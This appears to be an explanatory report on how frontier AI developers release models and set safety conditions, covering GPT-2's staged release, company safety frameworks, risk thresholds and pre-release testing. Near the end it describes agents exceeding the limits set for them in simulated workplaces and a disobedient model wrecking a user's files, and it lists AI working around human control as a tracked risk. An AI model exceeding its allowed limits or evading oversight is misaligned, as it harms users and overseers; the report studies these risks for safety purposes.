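# Releasing a frontier AI model as safely as possible, and holding competing developers to the same care

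## What it means to release a frontier model, and what "safe" can mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best known are language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands for other software. A developer trains a model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The weights store everything the model has learned. GPT-2, a language model that the American laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. It was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

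People use a model in one of two ways. Most send requests over the internet to servers that the developer runs or rents. The developer keeps the weights and can read the requests, refuse some of them, change the model quickly or close an account. Other users have a copy of the weights on their own machines. They can run it and train it further without the developer's knowledge, including in ways that undo the developer's precautions, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

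Release here means making a model available in any way to people outside the company that built it, from running a small trial to publishing the weights. The company's own staff may use the model for months beforehand. This internal deployment also carries risks, because the model can do damage inside the company and thieves can steal unpublished weights.

AI developers often say that they want to bring powerful AI into the world as safely as possible. Engineers in older industries use "safe" in a fairly exact sense. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, draw on an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Risk management reduces that risk to an acceptable level. A product that is safe in this sense still carries some risk after safeguards are in place, but somebody has judged that residual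 risk tolerable. The developers' stated aim doesn't specify who makes that judgement or what the alternative is. Taken literally, "as safely as possible" would mean not releasing the model at all, since that carries the least risk of misuse, but few people who use the phrase mean that.

### A technology with no fixed use

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of a general-purpose technology in 1995, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as their examples. Such a technology spreads through many sectors and keeps improving for a long time. It also makes other people's inventions more productive. A factory owner who buys electric motors, for example, gains most after redesigning the factory around them, and each redesign makes better motors worth developing. Frontier models clearly have the first two properties. The third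 usually takes years to show, because firms have to reorganise their work first.

No test can cover every use of a frontier model. Risk standards ask the maker to state the intended use, the likely users and the operating conditions at the outset, which is practical for a kettle because nearly all its uses can be listed. Ziosi and colleagues find that this step goes badly for frontier models, and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Developers have to consider foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses, since a skill used to correct grammar can also be used to write a fraudulent email. The methods for doing this remain immature, because what a model can do depends on how a user words the request, which tools the user attaches and what other software surrounds the model. Testers therefore sample possible uses, and usually concentrate on the few worst harms.

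If much of a general-purpose technology's value comes from what others build with it, a developer who withholds a model also holds back inventions that the developer could not have predicted. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the modest example that openly released multilingual models may be adaptable to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch. These losses are harder to see than the losses from misuse, because the news covers attacks but not software flaws that went unrepaired because someone lacked a tool.

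### From no release to open weights

Several arrangements lie between secrecy and publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The table follows those levels and adds what the developer still controls at each one.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can observe | What the developer can change or revoke |
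|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Its own staff's use | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | A weaker version, or access for a few, with more to follow | Effects of each stage before the next | The timing and terms of later stages; earlier ones only if hosted |
| Hosted | A website or app for simple requests and answers | Requests and answers | The model, its filters, any account |
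| Cloud or API (a programming interface) | Queries from the customer's own software, sometimes further training | Each customer's activity and volume | As for hosted access, plus limits on speed and volume |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some components such as training data held back | Little beyond the downloads themselves | Future versions only |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Little beyond the downloads themselves | Future versions only |

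Staged release fits the scale imperfectly, because it is a schedule and can end at any level. Gating, which means admitting only selected users, can also apply at different levels. A developer may gate a hosted service or a download, and a release to "trusted partners" is gated at whichever level the partners receive the model. Solaiman regards gating as a real barrier, but one that people are known to get around. Users share passwords and screens, and researchers who have received weights pass them to colleagues. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began in 2022 with hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

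The sharpest change in the table is between cloud access and download. At the levels above download, a developer who discovers a dangerous use can act on the discovery. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can still publish a warning or a better version, but the old copies go on working. Downloads also make outside scrutiny easier. A company that shows only samples can choose flattering ones, and Solaiman notes that some developers of image generators showed only animals or human silhouettes, which tells an outsider little about how the system depicts people. Hosted services allow questions and answers but limit deeper research. Independent researchers who have the weights can examine a model thoroughly without asking permission.

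Solaiman describes an underlying tension between concentrating power and limiting harm. Her survey shows that developers became more closed in their releases after 2019. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) generally remained more open, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution or commercial interests may explain this, and the trend alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

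### GPT-2, the first well-known staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It said it was concerned that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing among the likely abuses. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which later accounts often attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about what researchers should publish.

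In May OpenAI turned the refusal into a schedule:

| Month (2019) | Version published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.) In May it also began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. The considerations it gave for each step included how easily people could produce coherent text with a given size, how soon others would replicate the model, and what use or misuse had been found. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan.

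According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers suspected the decision was a bid for publicity and objected that secrecy made the results harder to verify, while people in AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity tactic. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

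Several researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, which made part of the debate moot. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking with OpenAI and others.

OpenAI published the full model in November and reported what it had learned over the nine months. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought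 too low a rate to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but said it could not be aware of every threat. Other groups had released larger models by then, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence on whether staging prevents harm. An absence of observed misuse could mean that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, that the delay worked, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, doubted at the time that staging helped with work so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, who had taken part in the release as OpenAI's policy director, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that technologists had made "some very confident claims". Willison (2024),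 in *GPT-2 five years later*, highlights Clark's comparison with financial markets, where an investor can correctly predict an event and still have little chance of timing it. Willison also noted that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20 by 2024.

The case also exposed a weakness in the procedure, since the developer chose who received early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to make that choice. The board could bring in testers the company would not think of, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

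### Four ideas of safe release

Even after GPT-2, people who take the risks seriously disagree about how a careful developer should behave. They disagree about whether developers best protect the public by learning from experience with released models, setting conditions for release, sharing models openly, or holding back.

OpenAI argued for learning from experience in a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said that society learns what a technology does by living with it, and that planning in a vacuum is very difficult because expert predictions about AI had mostly been wrong. It concluded that developers should release weaker systems early and correct mistakes while they are small, so that governments and the public can adjust in steps and avoid a situation in which there is only "one shot to get it right".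 This approach depends on the mistakes being small, on someone being able to correct them, and on lessons from a weak model carrying over to a strong one. GPT-2 gives reason to doubt the last assumption, because nine months of monitoring it for spam revealed nothing about what a far more capable model might do to computer security. OpenAI conceded that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, for instance if releases empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, and said it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

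A developer that expects a first mistake to be a large one will prefer to hold a model until it meets stated conditions. Companies publish such conditions in safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, this was the first time since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a major developer had judged a system too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had firmer grounds than OpenAI had. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and it gave selected organisations access so they could fix them first. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model before making models of this class broadly available.

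Nine weeks later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone and limited another, Mythos 5, to vetted partners, as Nolan (2026) reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, objected that the company had tacked on some guardrails and pushed the model out the door. A short wait doesn't prove bad faith, because a developer that meets its conditions is supposed to release. But outsiders can tell whether the developer met its conditions or dropped them only if it wrote them down beforehand and someone other than the developer checked that they were met. Withholding a model also gains little time when competitors are close behind.

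During the dispute over GPT-2, Hugh Zhang argued for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs, and argued that deception loses most of its force once the public knows it is possible. Stalin's retouched photographs worked on people who believed that photographs could not be faked. Zhang argued that Photoshop has done society little harm, even though any schoolchild can use it, because people now know better. On this view, secrecy about GPT-2 protected nobody and kept researchers from checking and extending the work. Solaiman records a political argument, which has probably held up better, that closed release leaves a few rich companies to decide how a powerful technology behaves and who may have it.

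Zhang exempted sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies from his rule, but a general-purpose model combines abilities the rule covers with abilities it exempts. The ability to write software overlaps with the ability to break it, and public awareness of an attack does not repair the computers under attack. Because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, a defender of openness has to explain what should happen when the same weights contain both kinds of ability.

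The remaining position is that developers should not build such systems at all. If tests sample only a fraction of possible uses, and a single theft of the weights can undo every restriction on access, then the model is already a hazard once it exists, and a decision about release comes too late to guarantee safety. OpenAI gave this position some support in its 2023 statement, writing that it would operate as if the risks were existential, but it held that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable because the benefits were too great. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in that answer, but the difficulty is the same whoever raises it. A developer that abstains is certain to give up the benefits, but removes the danger only if everyone else capable of building the system abstains too. A temporary halt faces a weaker form of the same objection.

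### What drugs and aircraft can teach

People who discuss AI often compare it to dangerous products that other industries release under rules. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its present stage, because they are all essential to a modern economy and can kill many people when badly designed or operated.

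Drug trials resemble a staged release. A company gives a new medicine to a small group of volunteers, then to larger ones, and stops if the results are bad. A regulator weighs the evidence before the drug is sold and can withdraw it afterwards. But a trial tests one substance, at stated doses, against one condition. Doctors do prescribe drugs for other purposes, but a language model has far more uses. A drug also mostly injures the people who take it, so a trial can count those injuries. When someone deliberately misuses a model, the victims are strangers, and a trial with willing volunteers can't show how often that happens. Amodei puts the usual passage through American or European drug regulation at seven to eight years. AI went in four years from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, so a model would be out of use before a trial of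 that length ended.

Aircraft certification fits better in one respect. The regulator approves a design against published technical standards, the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes, and the authorities can ground every aircraft of a type when a fault appears. Grounding works because authorities know where the aircraft are and airlines cannot duplicate them. A hosted model could come under similar rules, because its developer can switch it off everywhere at once. Downloaded weights could not, because anyone who holds them can copy them at almost no cost and retrain the copy into something that no inspector has seen.

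Updates complicate certification even for hosted models. A developer may revise a model or its filters many times a year, and some revisions close a dangerous gap. Requiring a new certificate for each revision would delay these repairs along with the changes that add risk. But if updates were exempt, the certificate would soon describe a different product. Aviation standards also rest on decades of accident investigation and well-understood physics, and Ziosi and colleagues find no comparable scientific consensus for frontier AI.

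Amodei implicitly accepts the point about unlimited uses in his own proposal, which would give government the power to block or reverse a release. It would require outside testing of the largest models for only four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. This limit makes the testing feasible but leaves out fraud, discrimination and any harm that nobody has yet thought of. He also expects that the comparison with airplanes may stop being apt, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

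## Setting the conditions for release in advance

A developer that plans to withhold a model until it meets certain conditions has to write those conditions before it knows what the model can do. If it waits until the model is finished, it will already have spent the money and promised the product, and it will tend to choose conditions the model meets. Developers therefore write their safety frameworks as if-then rules. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

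### From a feared harm to a rule

A developer first chooses which harms its release conditions will cover. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, AI that speeds up AI research or works around human control, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, which it marks as exploratory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 and now deals with it mainly through its usage rules.

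Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, even though the danger of cyberattacks led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic could withhold the model because it reserves the right to pause in cases the policy does not cover, but nobody could have predicted that decision from the thresholds.

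Next the developer writes a threat model for each harm, describing how it would come about. For a biological weapon, the developer asks who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, which of the missing steps a model could supply, and whether the attacker would use the public product or steal the weights. The answers determine which safeguards matter most. Filters on requests and responses provide most of the protection against a large number of amateurs using the public product, but little against a government laboratory that steals the weights and removes the filters.

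A capability threshold marks the point at which the model supplies enough of what the attacker lacks. Models improve between tests, so a prudent developer leaves a margin below the threshold. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes an "alert threshold" that Google places slightly below each critical level to signal that a model may reach that level before the next scheduled assessment. Anthropic once had a buffer meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. It dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

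The developer then names the safeguards required at each threshold. Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed required controls for a series of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for an argument instead. At the lower of its two weapons thresholds, for instance, a developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Filters and security measures are evidence for that case, and a developer may replace them as better ones appear.

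### The three frameworks in force

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google has published four, and Rijo found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026. OpenAI has used its second version since April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
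| Levels | Four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical in each category | Five critical levels and two lower "tracked" ones |
| What a crossing calls for | Safeguards the company plans for itself, beside stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | Stronger security and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

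Until February 2026, crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds obliged the company to have adequate safeguards in place, whatever other developers did. Each threshold now has two sets of measures. The first is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out regardless of what others do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic does not promise to take the second set of measures alone, for reasons related to its competitors.

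A developer's recommendations can differ widely from its own plans. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security at about level four of a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to defeat most operations by well-resourced state hackers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already applies to the lower threshold, extended to more kinds of use.

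In exchange, Anthropic agreed to grade itself publicly against a roadmap of safety goals and to issue a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, welcomes both measures in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

OpenAI defines its two levels briefly and in general terms. A model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open unprecedented new ones. Before revising the framework in 2025, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the revised framework, it may release a High model with adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would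 respond to a Critical model.

OpenAI needed rules for Critical, its most dangerous level, in August 2026, when it concluded that its model Astra might be Critical for cyberattack. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the company's framework and said it needed a broader approach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company confirmed the rating on 1 September under the existing framework. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It was therefore writing the rules for Critical when it already had a model at that level, which setting conditions in advance is meant to prevent.

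Google's latest revision added the tracked levels, which cover significant but not severe harm and call for proportionate safeguards. Google also raised the security it recommends at its critical levels for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, to stop insiders and attackers who do not work for a state. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, says its assessments include an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

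### One danger, three sets of thresholds

The three companies can be compared most closely on chemical and biological weapons, because all three cover them. Each threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Anthropic calls its thresholds "non-novel" and "novel" in its policy, and CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere.

| | Lower level | Higher level | Baseline for comparison |
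|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: a well-resourced team could create and use a new weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
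| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices with a basic technical background in creating a known threat | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the engineering or synthesis without human intervention | For High, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Tracked level: uplift for attackers with low to medium resources, where attacks could do significant but not severe harm | Critical level: uplift for the same attackers that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI at all |

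Anthropic and OpenAI divide their levels in roughly the same place, with amateurs and known weapons in the lower level and skilled people and new weapons in the higher one. Google considers the same attackers at both levels and separates the levels by the amount of harm. A model that gave amateurs nothing useful but let a well-funded team of scientists design a new pathogen would probably cross Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it crossed Google's critical level would depend on whether such a team still counted as having medium resources. A statement that a model is "below the critical threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which company's threshold it refers to.

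Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons in the most detail. The well-resourced team it describes has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The specialists the team would otherwise need number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These details make two assessors more likely to reach the same verdict. In March 2025 the corresponding threshold was substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised its threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Replacing a world-class specialist looks harder for a model than giving substantial uplift, though the new wording also covers teams that do not work for a state.

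### Absolute and marginal risk

The baselines matter because a developer can state a model's risk in two ways. Absolute risk is the harm expected from the model with its safeguards in place, regardless of what other developers have released. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds beyond what people could already do with other available systems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and 0.1% of them would succeed unaided, which makes one expected success. A new model without safeguards raises the rate to 0.3%, or three expected successes, so it adds two. A safeguard that blocks 90% of the added successes reduces them from two to 0.2, for a total of 1.2. A developer that had decided beforehand to accept at most 0.5 added successes could release the model with this safeguard but not without it.

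Now suppose a rival has already released a model that gives the attackers a 0.2% chance. The expected number of successes is then two, whatever the developer does. The developer's model, before safeguards, raises that number to three, so it adds only one, although nothing about the model has changed. The next developer can then use three as its baseline. If nine releases in a row each add one success, the expected number rises from one to ten, and every developer can truthfully report a small addition.

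The marginal figure shows what would change if this developer held back. With the rival's model on sale, holding back cannot bring the number of successful attacks below two. But the figure cannot show whether ten successful attacks are tolerable, and no developer in the series above ever has to consider that question.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, keeps the threshold from drifting, because a rival's later release does not count as something attackers already had. The release decision can still drift if developers justify each release by pointing to what their rivals have done. Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess the absolute risk that remains for each threat, and the company promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to what others have done. If absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic releases a model partly because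 it adds little to that risk, the company must set out how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected its decision. Disclosure does not prevent a series of such releases, because Anthropic sets no ceiling on absolute risk that would block a release whatever its competitors did.

### Who signs off

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. When marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers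 to judge the conclusions.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI says only that the advisory group "may" review the resulting determinations.

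According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body at Google must approve a safety case before broad release. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revised framework, welcomes the tracked levels and tighter security but calls the new governance section thin.

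The final decision thus rests inside the company in all three cases, whereas a drug company would still need a regulator's approval.

### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It grades twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company states how much risk it will accept, whether it ties measurable signs of danger to measurable tests of its safeguards, and whether it commits to pausing if the safeguards fall short.

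Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest (8%). The median was 18%. A company that matched the best developer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score if one company combined the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

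The low scores in the last column may mark areas where the science is missing, and the high score may mark one where companies could improve just by copying each other. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, though companies in other industries have long had internal auditors.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their chosen categories, which matters more after the Mythos case. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control over AI systems, most proposed research instead of the safeguards the criteria required. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across companies.

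A document's score is an imperfect guide to the company that wrote it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they commit to in writing, that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that grading involves judgement. They also drew their standard from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so a company could lose marks for managing risk differently. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

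A more basic difficulty with the method is that a grader who reads only the text would tend to prefer firm promises, even ones the company won't keep. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

A developer's conduct can also change while the text of its framework stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Google was meanwhile moving 90 people who assess its models' risks out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian report based on Quartz. Some of them worried about their independence and their access to the developers,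 but the team's head said that its work and access would not change. Even if OpenAI did disband its team and Google's team did lose independence or access, neither company would have had to change its framework, so a score based on the text would have stayed the same.

Still, a precise policy makes some of a company's conduct visible. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list on its website. The three-day delay counted as a lapse because the policy set a testing interval, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done.

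### Vague thresholds, set by the company they bind

The thresholds depend on words such as "severe", "significantly" and "sufficiently", and Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can seldom use the thresholds to predict what a company will do. The LessWrong post on OpenAI's revision similarly complains that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI says too little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Safety goals in older industries can be more specific. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which an engineer can check a design against.

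The company that has to meet a threshold can also rewrite it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that level for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's explanation was reasonable. It said the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a way to defeat the safeguards than from theft. It also said few employees would be able to steal the weights. But Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept this reasoning before the change took effect.

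Developers reply that setting precise conditions now would be false precision. Anthropic found that tests it had specified in advance went out of date, and that a three-month deadline led its teams to test more often but less well. It has rewritten its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 because the definition kept failing to capture what the company meant. It records each revision in a public log so that critics can see what changed and object.

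The reply is a reason a company might leave its tests unspecified, but it is less of a reason to omit tolerances, because a developer can say how many extra attacks it would accept without knowing how to count them. Flexibility also does the most harm when a model is close to a threshold, because the answer then depends on who is judging. If the model is far below the threshold, any assessor would reach the same answer, even with a vague definition and a stake in the result. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

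Anthropic accepts much of this. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

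## Testing the model before release

A capability threshold is only useful if testers can tell whether a model has crossed it. Before a release, they run capability tests to see what the model can do when they try to get its best performance, and behaviour tests to see what it tends to do unasked. Skill and disobedience can each be dangerous alone. An obedient model that is very good at breaking into computers will help a criminal who asks, and a model with modest skills that ignores its instructions can still wreck its user's files.

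### What the model can do at its best

To measure how much a model could help an attacker, testers have to assume that the attacker will try hard. They therefore often work with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse. They connect it to suitable software, let it work for a long time and give it several attempts. This effort is usually called elicitation. When OpenAI assessed its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it ran capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. It ran its tests for disallowed content at the lowest settings it offers, because most people use those. Both choices are sensible, but the disallowed-content tests give less evidence about how the model behaves when it reasons for a long time.

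The cheapest capability tests are benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. Simulations of a whole job cost more, and trials in which people attempt the job with the model's help cost even more, but both come closer to the harm the developer fears.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses narrow tasks and simulations to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The simulations take place in cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that mimic real systems.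 In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, making it the second model to complete the attack.

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task only two times in ten, an attacker can still try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance, ten attempts would give about an 89% chance of at least one success. Testers therefore usually care more about whether a model ever completes a dangerous task than about its average success rate.

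A low score shows that the testers did not get the model to do the task with the tools and time they had, but someone more patient might. A high score is also easy to misread, because a test can leave out whatever makes the real job hard. For example, a simulated network may have no staff watching for intruders, and a written biology exam does not involve handling living cells.

### A laboratory trial with novices

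Frontier models outperform experts on some benchmarks for planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether that knowledge helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief. This trial had 153 participants and ran from June to August 2025.

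The researchers randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together model a way of making a virus. The researchers registered their design in advance and fixed their statistical analysis before they learned which results belonged to which group. Independent judges assessed the outcomes.

The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so in the language-model group and about five (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any individual task. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to a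 model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

That interval includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about a moderate one, because so few people finished the sequence that it would probably have missed a true doubling of the completion rate. It is also relevant only to the lower weapons thresholds, since it did not test how much a model could help a team of scientists.

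The result shows that benchmark scores overstate what a beginner can achieve, at least with those models. It is uncertain how far this still holds. The researchers published in February 2026, months after the trial ended, and developers have since replaced the models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. A developer can't run a summer-long experiment before every release, so it will normally have to judge uplift from quicker tests that this trial gives some reason to distrust.

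### What the model does unasked

Behaviour tests have become more important because people now use models as agents, which carry out long tasks through other software with little supervision. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A tester gives the agent an ordinary assignment, usually in a simulated workplace, and sets limits on what it may touch. The simulation includes some reason or opportunity to exceed those limits. After many runs, people or other models read the records and count the runs in which the agent exceeded the limits, often grading how serious each case was.

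Finding no misconduct in testing does not show that a model's rate of misconduct is zero. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. In July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges using 122 runs spread over seven models. Even if all 122 runs had used a single model and shown no misconduct, its true rate could still be about 2.5%. A popular model may carry out millions of tasks, so even a much lower rate would produce many incidents.

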